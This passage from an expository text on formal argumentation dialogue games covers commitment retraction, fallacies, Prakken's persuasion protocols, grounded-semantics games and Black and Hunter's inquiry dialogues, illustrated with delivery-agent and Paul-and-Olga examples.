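2. North argues that a courier can do the round, since the load is light and the round is short. South is already committed to both premises.
3. South concedes the link between them: if the load is light and the round is short, a courier can do it.

South is now committed to f, j and (f and j) → a, where f is "the load is light", j is "the round is short" and a is "a courier can do the round". Together these imply a, North's original assertion, so South has to respond in the same turn. It could concede a, but then North would have persuaded it. It could retract j, but its own argument about the van needs j. Retracting the conditional would be pointless, since South could have challenged it instead of conceding it. South therefore retracts f, which it never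 had to defend and does not need, and its remaining commitments no longer imply a. Black makes the corresponding choice in Prakken's example.

If South had also been committed to "the load is two parcels" and "two parcels are a light load", it could not have retracted only f, because those two commitments would still have implied it. South would have had to retract one of them as well. An agent that wants to retract a statement may therefore have to work backwards through several others to find what else it must retract.

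### Hidden commitments

The retraction rules do not stop a participant from disowning something it plainly accepts. South could disown the claim that the load is light while knowing it is true. Walton and Krabbe therefore add a set of "dark-side" commitments, which participants bring to the dialogue and which stay fixed throughout. Participants may be unaware of their own dark-side commitments. In Walton's example, a man named Smith has often told his wife that family should come before work, but when their daughter falls ill at day care, he argues for staying at a business meeting. His wife infers that he is more committed to his job than his speeches suggested.

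Walton had used dark-side commitments in his own earlier games to deal with players who always reply "No commitment". Under one of his rules, if a player denies being committed to A when A is on the player's dark side, A moves at once to the player's public store. The player may not be able to retract it immediately, and the opponent can use it as a premise, so an evasive answer can make the player lose the game.

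Applying this rule requires knowing what is on the dark side, which Smith's wife can only guess. A designer could use an agent's belief base as its dark side, but then the rule is as hard to enforce between rival companies as one requiring sincerity. Prakken notes that dark-side commitments leave PPD without a public semantics, and he omits them from his analysis because an agent's unawareness of its own commitments is hard to model computationally.

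PPD's requirement that replies be complete causes another difficulty. When Paul argues that his car is safe because it has an airbag, Olga must concede or challenge the unstated premise that an airbag makes a car safe. If she concedes it, she must also concede that the car is safe, because she has already agreed that it has an airbag and her commitments now imply the conclusion. If she challenges it, Paul must argue for it at once. She cannot accept it as a rule of thumb and then give a counterargument, because PPD allows no counterarguments and its logic has no rules with exceptions.

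### Fallacies as breaches of the rules

Traditionally, a fallacy is an argument that seems valid but is not. Begging the question does not fit this definition, because "p, therefore p" is valid. Hamblin proposed explaining such fallacies as breaches of the rules of a dialogue. He judged arguments partly by what the participants accept. According to *Wittgenstein's Influence On Hamblin's Concept Of 'Dialectical'* (2010), his first dialectical criterion is that the premises must be accepted, and another is that the hearer would not have accepted the conclusion without the argument.

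This explanation works well for begging the question. White's last move in the circular dialogue is faulty because it offers Black, as a reason, a statement that Black is still waiting for White to justify. This fault is visible in the commitment stores but not in a graph of the logical relations between p and q.

It also works for the fallacy of many questions, as in "Have you stopped cheating on your income tax returns?" The respondent admits to cheating whether she answers yes or no. In Hamblin's system, the question would normally add the statement "I cheated and have stopped, or I cheated and have not stopped" to both stores. The respondent is then committed to having cheated before she has said anything, and needs to reply "No commitment". Walton points out that the same question is reasonable if she has already admitted to cheating. A designer can reflect this by allowing the question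 only when the respondent's store already contains what it presupposes.

Ordinary invalid arguments are harder to explain in this way. Suppose North argues that the brakes must be worn because the van is late and worn brakes always make it late. This is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, since the van could be late for other reasons. DC allows the move and treats the fallacy as a questionable claim, committing North to the extra premise that if the van is late and worn brakes always make it late, then the brakes are worn. It is up to South to challenge this premise, and if South misses the mistake and says nothing, it becomes committed to the premise too.

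A student in the McMaster seminar objected that acceptance is too weak a standard for good arguments, and suggested combining it with a standard of knowledge. Two agents that share a false belief can argue from it without breaking any rule. Hamblin thought that truth and validity were concepts for onlookers, since a participant who tells another "you're right" is only expressing agreement. A protocol can indeed check only what the participants accept, so following its rules does not make an argument good by any standard beyond their own.

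The rules also differ between types of dialogue, so someone has to decide which type a conversation belongs to before calling anything in it a fallacy. Walton considers a circular argument a fault in an inquiry, where the premises should be better established than the conclusion, but tolerable in a quarrel. He cites a 1989 exchange in the Canadian parliament in which the opposition leader, John Turner, asked why the finance minister did not apply a proposed sales tax to his party's election lies. The remark had the form of a question, which is allowed in a debate, so Walton has to interpret it as a shift into quarrelling before he can call it a fallacy. *Ideal model of critical dialogue*, a textbook chapter, restricts fallacies to discussions aimed at resolving a difference of opinion, and advises readers to assume in doubtful cases that a discussion has that aim. This assumption gives readers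 a way to decide, but it means that some jokes will count as fallacies.

*Formalism and Informalism in Theories of Reasoning and Argument* goes further and denies that informal fallacies are "formally characterizable in any useful way", because understanding real arguments takes knowledge of their subject. This seems too strong for begging the question and many questions, since a simple record of commitments provides much of what is needed to characterize them. It is more convincing for cases like Turner's, where the difficulty is interpreting what someone said.

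A final objection is that the rules can beg the question. DL3 does not let a participant withdraw a conditional that expresses an immediate consequence, such as "if P or Q, and not P, then Q". Some logicians reject this principle, and the philosopher John Woods pointed out that they cannot say so in DL3 without breaking its rules. Delivery agents built with the same logic will never have this dispute, but when logicians do, the rule decides it in advance. Graham Priest and Mackenzie suggested using whatever principles people accept in practice. *Dialethic Dialogue* replies that a defender of classical logic may reject that method too, and concludes that the debate then seems to stop unless one side gives way.

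## Persuasion protocols and how they decide the winner

Commitment rules track what each participant has claimed and conceded, but a persuasion dialogue also has to produce a winner. The simplest method is to compare the participants' commitment stores at the end.

### Pure persuasion and conflict resolution

Prakken, in *Models of Persuasion Dialogue*, uses the term pure persuasion for systems in which the final commitments alone settle the outcome. Let *t* be the disputed statement, *d* a finished dialogue, and C_a(*d*) participant *a*'s commitment store at the end of it. In pure persuasion:

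- A proponent of *t* wins if and only if *t* ∈ C_a(*d*) for every proponent and opponent *a*.
- An opponent of *t* wins if and only if *t* ∉ C_a(*d*) for every proponent and opponent *a*.

The dialogue stops as soon as either condition holds. When Paul retracts *safe*, neither store contains it, so Olga wins. But she hasn't won on her own claim, *not safe*, because Paul never accepted it. If the system treated *not safe* as a second topic, that topic would have no winner.

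In Walton and Krabbe's PPD, a pure persuasion system, dialogues end after a fixed number of turns, so they can end without a winner. Dialogues in DiaLaw, Lodder's system for legal disputes, continue until both participants have the same commitments. The first speaker wins if he still maintains his opening claim.

All other persuasion systems are for conflict resolution and have to meet only a weaker condition. If a proponent *a* wins, then *t* ∈ C_a(*d*), and if an opponent *a* wins, then *t* ∉ C_a(*d*). The winner must therefore still hold its original view, but the loser may too. For example, a court can convict a suspect who maintains his innocence throughout the trial.

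A protocol can use logic instead of a judge to decide the winner. Gordon's Pleadings Game models the stage of an Anglo-American civil case at which the parties identify what they disagree about. If some claims remain in dispute, nobody wins and the case goes to court. Otherwise, the plaintiff wins if his main claim follows defeasibly from the shared background theory. Any claim or premise that one party concedes to the other is added to this theory, so a defendant can lose because of premises he conceded.

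In pure persuasion, a participant who never gives in can never lose. Stubborn participants also rarely run out of things to say, since they can always look for new information. Prakken therefore wanted an outcome rule that gives a current winner at every stage, so that the participants can stop whenever they like and still have a result. One such rule would collect all the premises that nobody has challenged or retracted and run a separate logic program on them. Prakken instead chose to derive the result from the replies, which he considers a more realistic model of human dialogue.

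### Attacks and surrenders

*Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation* (Prakken, 2005) presents a framework in which every move after the first targets an earlier move by the other participant and either attacks it or surrenders to it.

| Target | Attacking replies | Surrendering replies |
|---|---|---|
| claim φ | why φ | concede φ |
| why φ | an argument for φ | retract φ |
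| an argument for φ | why ψ, where ψ is a premise; a counterargument that defeats the argument | concede ψ, where ψ is a premise; concede φ |
| concede φ or retract φ | none | none |

Nobody can reply to a surrender, because it ends that line of the dispute. A few rules apply in all of Prakken's protocols:

- The dialogue opens with a claim or an argument.
- A participant may give several replies to the same target, even in later turns, but may not repeat one.
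- A participant may not take back a surrender by making the corresponding attack. Having conceded that the car has an airbag, Olga cannot ask why it has one.
- A participant must concede a statement where the other side introduced it. If Olga accepts that the car is safe, she has to concede Paul's opening claim, not the conclusion of the argument he later gave for it.

Each attacking move is then either *in* or *out*, and so is the opening claim. A move is *in* if the other participant has surrendered to it, or if all the attacking replies to it are *out*. Otherwise it is *out*. A move with no replies is therefore *in*, and one can work out the rest of the tree from its tips back to the first move. The proponent is the current winner if the first move is *in*, and the opponent is if it is *out*. A finite dialogue always has exactly one current winner.

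The rule for surrenders needs refining when an argument has several premises. Suppose Paul had argued that his car is safe because it has an airbag and good brakes. Olga might concede the airbag and ask why he thinks the brakes are good. If her concession surrendered the whole argument, the argument would be *in* permanently and her question would be pointless. Conceding a premise must therefore protect only that premise, and a player surrenders the argument only by conceding its conclusion. An implementer could get this wrong, because the second clause of Prakken's formal definition, read literally, counts any surrendering reply. His comments on the Paul and Olga dialogue make sense only on the narrower reading.

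### Paul and Olga in the lead

Prakken's framework does not let Olga introduce a counterargument by first claiming *not safe* and waiting for Paul to ask why. She has to state the argument at once, so the dialogue is two moves shorter than before and the later moves have new numbers. This is the tree after Paul attacks the reliability of newspapers:

```
P1  claim safe                                    in
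 └ O2  why safe                                   out
    └ P3  safe since airbag                       in
       ├ O4  concede airbag                       (surrender)
       └ O5  not safe since newspaper reports     out
          ├ P6  concede newspaper reports         (surrender)
          └ P7  so what since papers unreliable   in
```

P7 has no replies, so it is *in*. This makes O5 *out*, although Paul has conceded O5's premise. P3 then has no successful attacker, so it is *in*. This makes O2 *out* and P1 *in*, so Paul is ahead.

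Olga now gives her argument about the car's top speed, as a second attack on P3:

```
P1  claim safe                                    out
 └ O2  why safe                                   in
    └ P3  safe since airbag                       out
       ├ O4  concede airbag                       (surrender)
       ├ O5  not safe since newspaper reports     out
       │  ├ P6  concede newspaper reports         (surrender)
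       │  └ P7  so what since papers unreliable   in
       └ O8  not safe since high maximum speed    in
```

P7 still defeats O5, but P3 is *in* only if all its attackers are *out*, and O8 is *in*. Paul's argument therefore fails, and Olga's original question is unanswered again. If they stopped here, she would win without any retraction from Paul.

### Keeping to the point

Prakken also uses the status of moves to keep the dialogue focused. A move is relevant if making its target *out* would make the speaker the current winner. After P7, for example, Olga can make a relevant attack on P7 or P3. After O8, Paul can attack O8 or answer O2 again with a new argument, perhaps from a crash test. Another attack on O5 would be irrelevant, because O5 is already *out*.

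The same test applies to surrenders. Paul's retraction of *safe* is relevant because a new argument at the same point would have put him ahead. It also ends the dialogue, since O2 is then permanently *in* and Paul has no relevant move left.

Prakken compares three protocols. The liberal one allows any well-formed reply, and after the first two moves either participant may speak at any time. This lets participants waste effort. Suppose North argues that the van's brake pads are thin because the March inspection report says so and the report is reliable. South asks why North thinks the report says so. North retracts that premise and argues instead that a mechanic measured the pads. South may still argue at length that the report is unreliable, although North no longer relies on it.

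The second protocol requires every reply to be relevant and always gives the turn to the current loser. In each turn, a participant can make relevant surrenders and then one attack, which puts them ahead and passes the turn. Paul and Olga's dialogue follows this pattern, as in O4 and O5. Olga can still return to an earlier point and leave P7 unanswered, but she cannot give both her arguments against P3 in the same turn, because the first puts her ahead.

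A third protocol allows this by requiring only weak relevance. An attack is weakly relevant if it gives the speaker a new way of winning or removes one of the hearer's. Olga could then put forward both arguments together, and Paul would have to defeat both to regain the lead. The protocol suits parliamentary debates, where speakers cannot reply to each point as it comes up.

Relevance in this sense depends only on the structure of the dialogue. Prakken gives the example of an argument that someone owes 50,000 dollars because the earth is round. Even an argument this silly is relevant if it is in the right place in the tree.

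### When the winner matches the logic

The current winner should be the participant whom the exchanged premises support, but this can fail if somebody overlooks an argument. Suppose the dispute had gone like this:

1. Paul: My car is safe, since it has a Model X airbag.
2. Olga: It is not safe, since newspapers report that airbags explode.
3. Paul: That proves nothing, since the newspapers blamed every make when the manufacturer recalled only Model X.

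Nothing attacks Paul's second argument, so he is ahead. But he has said that his car has a Model X airbag and that the manufacturer recalled Model X, which gives Olga the premises for a strong argument against him. She should be winning, yet she remains behind until she notices this.

Prakken therefore proves his main result only for "logically completed" dialogues, in which the participants have already made every counterargument of this kind. He also excludes arguments that their speakers failed to support. An argument is *defended* if no challenge to its premises remains unanswered and the speaker has retracted no part of it. In a finite, logically completed dialogue without surrenders, the proponent is the current winner if and only if the dialogue contains an argument for the disputed statement that is in the grounded extension of all the arguments one can build from the premises of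 the defended arguments.

This result holds for all three protocols. It establishes soundness, meaning that a proponent who is ahead has the support of the logic. It also establishes the converse, which Prakken calls fairness, that a proponent with the support of the logic is ahead.

The ban on surrenders is necessary because Olga could concede *safe* by mistake and give Paul a win he hasn't earned. Strictly, the result does not cover the original Paul and Olga dialogue, which contains two concessions, although neither changes the status of any move. Prakken also assumes that if one argument defeats another, it still does so after either side adds support for its premises. This excludes logics, such as Pollock's, that judge an argument by its weakest link.

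Real participants will seldom complete a dialogue in this sense, so Prakken also considers the case where they stop and then use only arguments built from the defended premises. If the proponent can force a win under that restriction, the logic supports his position. Prakken proves the converse only where the set of available arguments stays the same. Otherwise, someone may use the defended premises to answer an old challenge, which brings an undefended argument back into play and can overturn the result.

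All these results concern the premises the participants put forward. If Paul invents a premise and Olga doesn't challenge it, the premise counts in his favour like any other.

### Games for the grounded extension

Other games do not allow challenges to premises and start from a fixed attack graph that both players can see. They determine whether an argument is in the grounded extension. In the standard version, on which Prakken's proofs rely, the proponent puts forward an argument, and the players then take turns giving an argument that defeats the other's last one. The proponent may not repeat an argument, and a player who cannot move loses. An argument is in the grounded extension exactly when the proponent has a winning strategy for it.

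In a single game of this kind, the opponent tries only one line of attack, so the result shows little. Caminada and Podlaszewski object in *Grounded Semantics as Persuasion Dialogue* that seeing one attacker answered gives no reason to believe that the others fail too. In their game, the proponent claims that an argument is *in* and, when the opponent asks why, answers that all its attackers are *out*. The opponent then questions each attacker in turn, and the proponent has to name an argument that attacks it and is *in*. The opponent concedes only what its earlier concessions imply. To prevent circular arguments, the proponent may not give a reason already stated but not yet conceded.

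Caminada and Podlaszewski prove that an argument is in the grounded extension if and only if the proponent wins at least one possible game about it. This does not mean that he can always win, as Caminada, in *A Discussion Game for Grounded Semantics*, later acknowledged. An example with the delivery van shows how he can lose:

- A: The van leaves at noon, because North has booked it.
- B: The van does not leave, because its driver is ill.
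- C: A relief driver will take over.
- D: No driver is working, because there is a strike.
- E: The union called off the strike this morning.

B and D attack A, C attacks B, D attacks C, and E attacks D. Nothing attacks E, so E is in the grounded extension. E defends C against D, and together C and E defend A.

In Caminada and Podlaszewski's game, the proponent claims A and explains that B and D are both *out*. If the opponent first asks about D, the proponent names E and goes on to win. If the opponent first asks about B instead, the proponent names C, and the opponent asks why C is *in*. The only possible reason is that D is *out*, which the proponent has already said and the opponent has not conceded. The rule against circles forbids the proponent from repeating it, so he loses, although A is in the grounded extension and his argument isn't circular.

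The problem arises because the proponent has to list the attackers himself. In Caminada's later game, the opponent brings them up. The proponent says that an argument "has to be the case", and the opponent replies that one of its attackers "can be the case", which means only that nobody has ruled it out. The opponent must concede an argument once it has retracted all the attackers, and must retract an attacker once it has conceded something that attacks it. The same dispute then goes as follows:

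| Move | Player | What the player says | Why the move is legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proponent | A has to be the case | opening move |
| 2 | Opponent | B can be the case | B attacks A |
| 3 | Proponent | C has to be the case | C attacks B |
| 4 | Opponent | D can be the case | D attacks C |
| 5 | Proponent | E has to be the case | E attacks D |
| 6 | Opponent | concedes E | nothing attacks E |
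| 7 | Opponent | retracts D | it has conceded E |
| 8 | Opponent | concedes C | it has retracted D |
| 9 | Opponent | retracts B | it has conceded C |
| 10 | Opponent | concedes A | it has retracted B and D |

Starting with D instead of B would not help the opponent, as the proponent would answer with E and later use C against B.

The game also ends, and the proponent loses, if either player repeats an argument that has already been used. In the Nixon example, the proponent argues that Nixon must be a pacifist, and the opponent replies that he may not be one. The proponent can only repeat his argument, so he loses. This is the correct result because neither argument is in the grounded extension.

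Caminada proves that the proponent has a winning strategy exactly when the argument is in the grounded extension. The strategy relies on numbering the arguments. An accepted argument without attackers gets 1, and any other accepted argument gets one more than its highest-numbered attacker. A rejected argument gets one more than its lowest-numbered accepted attacker. In the example, E gets 1, D gets 2, C gets 3, B gets 4 and A gets 5. If the proponent always answers with the lowest-numbered accepted attacker, the numbers fall until the opponent has to concede, so no argument is repeated.

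With this strategy, the game takes two moves for each argument that comes up, so the five arguments here take ten moves. In the standard game, the number of moves can grow exponentially. A proponent who wins even one of Caminada's games has shown that his argument is in the grounded extension, but losing doesn't show that the argument is outside it, because he may have chosen the wrong reply.

These guarantees depend on the graph being fixed. Prakken showed that when the players of the standard game supply the premises as they go, the premises may support the proponent's claim even though the proponent has no way to continue and win. He also showed that a version of the guarantee holds for protocols that allow every relevant move, which is another reason to let participants return to earlier points.

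### Dialogues as explanations

Caminada designed his game partly for people who want to know why a computer program gave them a piece of advice. A user could play the opponent, raising objections and seeing how the program answers.

*Dialogue-Based Explanations for Logical Reasoning Using Structured Argumentation* (Ho and Schlobach, 2025) applies a similar idea to inconsistent databases. In its example, a university database lists Victor as the teacher of a graduate course, which makes him a full professor and therefore a researcher. It also lists him as both the teacher and a teaching assistant of an undergraduate course, but teaching assistants cannot be researchers or lecturers. A user asks whether Victor is a researcher.

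Existing methods would list the facts that support the answer and the facts that conflict with it. Ho and Schlobach object that such a list gives no steps of reasoning and omits a fact that weakens the objection. Their system produces a dialogue instead:

1. The proponent argues that Victor is a researcher because he teaches a graduate course and so is a full professor.
2. The opponent argues that he is a teaching assistant on the undergraduate course and so cannot be a researcher.
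3. The proponent answers that he teaches that course, which makes him a lecturer and not an assistant.
4. The opponent has no further argument and concedes.

This shows only that Victor is *possibly* a researcher, because someone could equally well defend the claim that he is a teaching assistant. Under Caminada's rules the proponent would lose, because the opponent could answer the third move by repeating the teaching-assistant argument, which conflicts with the lecturer argument, and that repetition would end the game. An explanation of this kind therefore has to include, for the user, the standard of acceptance that the dialogue meets.

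Ho and Schlobach prove that their dialogues are sound and complete for three standards of acceptance. Credulous acceptance requires at least one defensible position to include the argument, sceptical acceptance requires all of them to include it, and the third standard requires the argument to be in the grounded extension. The dialogues also cover conflicts among three or more statements, which earlier dialogue models of this kind could not represent. Ho and Schlobach describe the dialogues as "arguably more intuitive" than other explanations, but their proofs don't show whether users find them so.

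### Free and strict reply rules

A designer who wants short dialogues can allow only one move per turn and one reply to each move. Prakken thinks this may be best when time or resources are short. But it can be unfair. In the dispute about the recalled airbag, Olga uses her only reply to Paul's first argument before he mentions the recall, which gives her a better argument that she can no longer use.

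The Toulouse and Liverpool group's strict persuasion protocol has built-in attitudes that set how cautious each agent is. When Prakken ran Paul and Olga's dispute through it under several assumptions about their caution, either the dialogue ended almost at once or only one of them got to develop an argument. The protocol guarantees short dialogues, but it would be a poor choice for finding out what two agents have to say to each other. Prakken's own protocols let both sides be heard, but the dialogues are longer and a participant can lie or stall.

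Prakken gives an abstract counterexample to the idea that free replies combine well with a rule that each participant's commitments must stay consistent. In a version with the delivery agents, North argues that the van can go because it is loaded and the driver is free. When South asks why North thinks the van is loaded, North says that someone has signed the loading log. South challenges this, and North offers a different reason, that a camera shows the van is full. South then argues that the driver is not free, because nobody has signed the log and drivers must wait until somebody does.

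North could rightly answer that an unsigned log does not hold up the driver when the camera shows a full van. But this answer relies on the premise "nobody has signed the log", and North is still committed to the opposite. North cannot retract its earlier statement either, because the retraction would not affect who is winning and is therefore irrelevant, so North loses a dispute that it should win. A designer could avoid this by always allowing a participant to retract a statement that blocks its next move, though Prakken leaves open whether allowing retractions would restore fairness.

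Cross-examination is harder to accommodate. In Prakken's example, a witness says that the suspect was at home with him on a certain day. The prosecutor asks whether the witness is a student, then whether the day was in the summer holiday, and he says yes each time. Then she asks, "Aren't all students away during the summer holiday?"

The framework forbids her first two questions because they neither attack nor surrender to anything the witness has said. She could instead state her whole argument at once, that he was not at home because he is a student and it was the holiday. That attack would be legal, but her questions work because the witness doesn't know where they lead. If he heard the whole argument first, he could deny one of the premises before committing himself to it.

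Mackenzie's DC and Walton and Krabbe's PPD can represent this exchange because they have a separate *question* move, but they also allow questions that lead nowhere. When the prosecutor asks her first question, nobody else can tell whether it is relevant, because that depends on a plan she has good reason to hide. A designer could allow a limited number of questions regardless of relevance, record the answers as commitments, and apply the relevance rule only once the prosecutor starts to argue from them. Prakken suggests that explicit replies suit verbal contests better than dialogues meant mainly to investigate.

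## Inquiry protocols for building a conclusion from separate knowledge

The participants in an inquiry want to find out whether something is true, and neither has a position to defend. Each may have only part of the evidence, so an inquiry protocol has to bring the relevant pieces together even though neither participant knows what the other has.

Black and Hunter, in *An Inquiry Dialogue System*, designed an inquiry protocol with medicine in mind. Most dialogue systems only define the legal moves, but theirs also has a strategy that picks exactly one at each turn. Two agents that follow this strategy can therefore generate a whole dialogue, and a designer can prove what they will conclude.

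### Beliefs, moves and the query store

A belief in this system is a pair (φ, *L*), where φ is a fact, such as *a*, or a rule, such as *a* → *b*, and *L* is a preference level (1, 2, 3 and so on). Lower numbers mark more preferred beliefs. For example, a rule from an established clinical guideline might have level 1, and a rule from a small trial level 3. All beliefs, including facts, are defeasible.

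An argument is a minimal consistent set of beliefs from which its claim follows. Its level is that of its least preferred belief. An argument attacks another by contradicting its conclusion or one of the steps towards it, and succeeds if its level is at least as good as that of the part it attacks.

There are only three moves:

- *Open* starts a dialogue on a topic.
- *Assert* puts forward an argument and adds its premises to the speaker's commitment store.
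- *Close* proposes to end the current dialogue, which ends only if the other agent also closes on the next move. Otherwise it continues, and the first agent may find that it has more to contribute.

The agents do not need *why*, because every assertion comes with its reasons. They cannot retract anything either, so the commitment stores only grow.

Black and Hunter distinguish two kinds of inquiry. In an argument inquiry, the agents jointly build arguments for a claim. In a warrant inquiry, they also build the counterarguments and decide whether these defeat the original argument.

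The topic of an argument inquiry is a rule. Opening the inquiry creates a query store containing the rule's premises and conclusion, so the query store for b → c is {b, c}. The agents may then assert only arguments for statements in the query store. They may also open an argument inquiry on any rule whose conclusion is in the query store. They may not repeat an assertion or open the same inquiry twice.

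Black and Hunter call their strategy exhaustive. At each turn, an agent does the first of these that it can:

1. Assert a legal argument that it can build from its own beliefs and the other agent's commitment store.
2. Open a legal argument inquiry on a rule that it believes.
3. Close the current dialogue.

If there are several candidates, an arbitrary numbering of the statements decides between them. Black and Hunter consider this sufficient because the agents eventually make all the moves that could matter.

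### Building an argument together

Suppose North and South want to know whether the firm must hire a second van today (c). North believes that the bridge is closed (a) and that if the noon round runs late, the firm must hire a second van (b → c). South believes that if the bridge is closed, the noon round runs late (a → b). Neither agent can derive c alone. Under the exhaustive strategy, the argument inquiry goes like this:

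| Move | Agent | What the agent does | Current query store |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | North | opens an inquiry on b → c | {b, c} |
| 2 | South | opens an inquiry on a → b | {a, b} |
| 3 | North | asserts a | {a, b} |
| 4 | South | asserts b, since a and a → b | {a, b} |
| 5 | North | closes the inquiry on a → b | {a, b} |
| 6 | South | closes it too | {b, c} again |
| 7 | North | asserts c, since a, a → b and b → c | {b, c} |
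| 8 | South | closes the inquiry on b → c | {b, c} |
| 9 | North | closes it too | none |

South can open its inquiry at move 2 without knowing whether the bridge is closed, because it only needs a rule that might lead to b. At move 4, South can use a, which was not among its own beliefs, because North is now publicly committed to it. North could build the full argument for c at move 5, but c is not in the inner query store, so North has to wait until the inner dialogue ends.

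The outcome is the set of all arguments for statements in the original query store that one can build from the two commitment stores together. Here it contains an argument for b and an argument for c.

### Deciding whether the argument stands

The topic of a warrant inquiry is a fact, such as c. The first argument that either agent asserts for it becomes the root of a tree, and the children of each argument are the arguments that defeat it. After that, the agents may assert only arguments that change the tree. To find arguments that neither can build alone, they may open argument inquiries inside the warrant inquiry. They may open one on a rule for the topic if the tree has no root yet, or on a rule whose conclusion contradicts something that already follows from the commitment stores.

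Restrictions on each branch prevent circular and endless disputes. An argument may not repeat all or part of an earlier argument in the branch. The arguments on each side must be consistent with one another. If an argument defeats its target by only matching it in strength, any reply must be stronger than that argument.

As in Prakken's persuasion protocols, one evaluates the tree from its leaves to its root. An argument is undefeated if all its children are defeated, and the topic is warranted if the root is undefeated.

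Now suppose that South also believes that today's noon round has no stops across the river (d), and North believes that such a round does not run late (d → not b). These two beliefs have level 1 and the original three have level 2. North opens a warrant inquiry on c, and the agents first build the argument for c as before. Since b now follows from their commitments, North may open an argument inquiry on d → not b. South asserts d, and North asserts not b. The whole dialogue takes 19 moves and produces this tree:

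```
c      since a, a → b, b → c     level 2   defeated
 └ not b  since d, d → not b     level 1   undefeated
```

The counterargument's attack succeeds because it targets the step to b, which has level 2. Nothing defeats the counterargument, so the agents find no warrant for hiring a second van. North has supplied the rule that defeats its own argument, which an agent trying to win a persuasion dialogue would have withheld. If that rule had level 3, the counterargument would also have level 3, its attack would fail, and c would be warranted.

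North might also have heard about a late order from across the river, and so believe not d at level 1:

```
c      since a, a → b, b → c     level 2   undefeated
 └ not b  since d, d → not b     level 1   defeated
    └ not d                      level 1   undefeated
```

Here not d wins through a tie, which reinstates the argument for hiring the van. This standard is less cautious than the grounded extension. The agents' evidence for d and not d is equally good, so the grounded extension would accept neither, and it would not accept c. Black and Hunter believe their system could use Dung's standards instead.

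### What the agents are guaranteed to find

Black and Hunter compare each dialogue's outcome with what a single agent could conclude from both belief bases combined, Σ₁ ∪ Σ₂. An argument inquiry is sound if every argument in its outcome can be built from these pooled beliefs. It is complete if its outcome includes every argument that can be built from the pooled beliefs for a statement in the query store. Black and Hunter prove that all argument inquiries that follow the exhaustive strategy are sound and complete.

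Soundness holds because an agent asserts only what it can build from its own beliefs and the other agent's commitments, so nothing from outside their pooled beliefs can enter either commitment store.

Completeness follows from the state of the dialogue when it ends. Both agents have closed, so neither has anything left to assert or open. If either holds a fact that is in the query store, one of them must have asserted it. If either holds a rule for a statement in the query store, one of them must have opened an inquiry on that rule, which put its premises into a new query store. The same reasoning applies to those premises, and so on down to the facts. The dialogue must end because the belief bases are finite and the agents cannot repeat moves.

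In warrant inquiry, the tree built from the commitment stores is provably identical to the tree that the agents' pooled beliefs would give for the same root. This holds however the beliefs are divided between the agents. Some earlier results of this kind assumed that one agent could build each argument alone, or that both agents had the same rules.

The words "for the same root" matter because the outcome depends only on the first argument asserted for the topic. Suppose North has a weak argument for hiring a van (c), based on a customer's hint at a large order. South knows that the customer has changed its mind, but has a much better argument for c, which is that their own van is due for repair. If South opens the warrant inquiry, North moves next and its weak argument becomes the root. South defeats it but may not assert its own argument for c, because that would not change the tree. The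 dialogue ends without a warrant. If North had opened the inquiry, South's argument would have become the root and c would have been warranted. Completeness in Black and Hunter's sense holds in both cases, but a designer who wants to know whether *any* argument for c survives would have to build a tree for each one.

An earlier inquiry protocol, by Amgoud, Maudet, Parsons and Wooldridge of the Toulouse and Liverpool group, can miss an argument. Black (2006), in *A Generative Framework for Argumentation-Based Inquiry Dialogues*, gives an example in which two agents want an argument for p. The first believes q → p, and the second believes r and r → p. The first asserts q → p, the second accepts it, and both then pass, which ends the dialogue. The second agent could have built an argument for p from its own beliefs, and under the exhaustive strategy it would have asserted that argument in its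 first move. Black adds that the group deliberately kept its protocols simple in order to study their properties.

Black also defines a second strategy, which prunes redundant parts of the tree in a warrant inquiry. The strategy is still sound and complete, and its tree is sometimes smaller than the exhaustive one and never larger.

### Honesty and thoroughness

All these guarantees require both agents to follow the strategy, because the protocol itself lets an agent close at every turn or assert things it does not believe. Black and Hunter point out that their warrant inquiry protocol is quite similar to Prakken's liberal protocol for persuasion. In their view, inquiry differs from persuasion in how the agents choose among the legal moves.

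In *Agent Strategies for ABA-based Information-seeking and Inquiry Dialogues*, Fan and Toni separate two requirements that the exhaustive strategy combines. A truthful agent states only what it believes. A thorough agent does not pass while it has a truthful and legal contribution to make. Their agents use assumption-based argumentation, in which arguments consist of rules and assumptions, and one argument attacks another by deriving the contrary of an assumption the other uses. Agents contribute single rules, assumptions and contraries instead of whole arguments.

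Fan and Toni's example comes from the film *Twelve Angry Men*. Two jurors agree that the boy is innocent unless the trial has proven him guilty, and that believing either of two witnesses would prove him guilty. Juror 8 can dismiss the first witness because the second contradicts him. Juror 8 also knows that poor eyesight would discredit the second witness, but only Juror 9 knows that this witness has poor eyesight. Neither juror can clear the boy alone, but they can by combining what they know.

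Fan and Toni also define a thorough strategy, in which agents build arguments but never attack, much as in an argument inquiry. In another strategy, suited to an agent seeking information, the agent asks the opening question and then only passes. They report soundness and completeness results for both inquiry and information-seeking. Completeness here means that if some dialogue achieves the goal, then some dialogue that uses their strategies also does.

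### Why not simply pool the beliefs?

Agents could reach the conclusion that their combined beliefs support by simply pooling those beliefs. Black and Hunter accept that this may be best in some settings, such as software for collaborative learning. But they argue that privacy often rules it out, particularly in medicine, and that large belief bases may be impractical to send. In their system, agents share only beliefs that could be relevant to the topic. Juror 9 also knows that one witness is blonde and the other is poor, and such a filter would keep both facts out of the discussion.

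Black and Hunter's medical example shows the limits of this reply. An agent with a patient's records knows that she has breast pain, that the pain is non-cyclical and that she is pregnant. A surgeon's agent has one rule that recommends a mammogram for non-cyclical pain and a more preferred rule against mammograms in pregnancy. (Black and Hunter warn readers not to rely on the medicine.) After 17 moves, the agents find that the argument for a mammogram is defeated. By then all five beliefs are in the commitment stores, although a single message from one agent to the other would have been enough. Real medical records contain far more irrelevant information, so the dialogue could save a lot of communication there, but Black and Hunter do not measure how much.

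The privacy argument is weaker, because the strategy protects only irrelevant beliefs and discloses more than the final arguments need. The patient's agent reports her pain before anyone has established that it is non-cyclical, and if it had been cyclical, the disclosure would have served no purpose. Opening an inquiry on a rule also reveals the rule. An agent that withholds a relevant secret departs from the strategy, so the completeness guarantee no longer applies. Nothing stops a curious agent from opening inquiries on one topic after another. Agents that want to keep their beliefs from each other might do better to send them to a trusted third party that returns only the conclusion.

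Even setting aside whether they are true, pooled beliefs are also not always the right benchmark. Black and Hunter give the example of a medical student discussing a diagnosis with a consultant, where the ideal outcome might be whatever the consultant would conclude alone.

### Arguments with unstated premises

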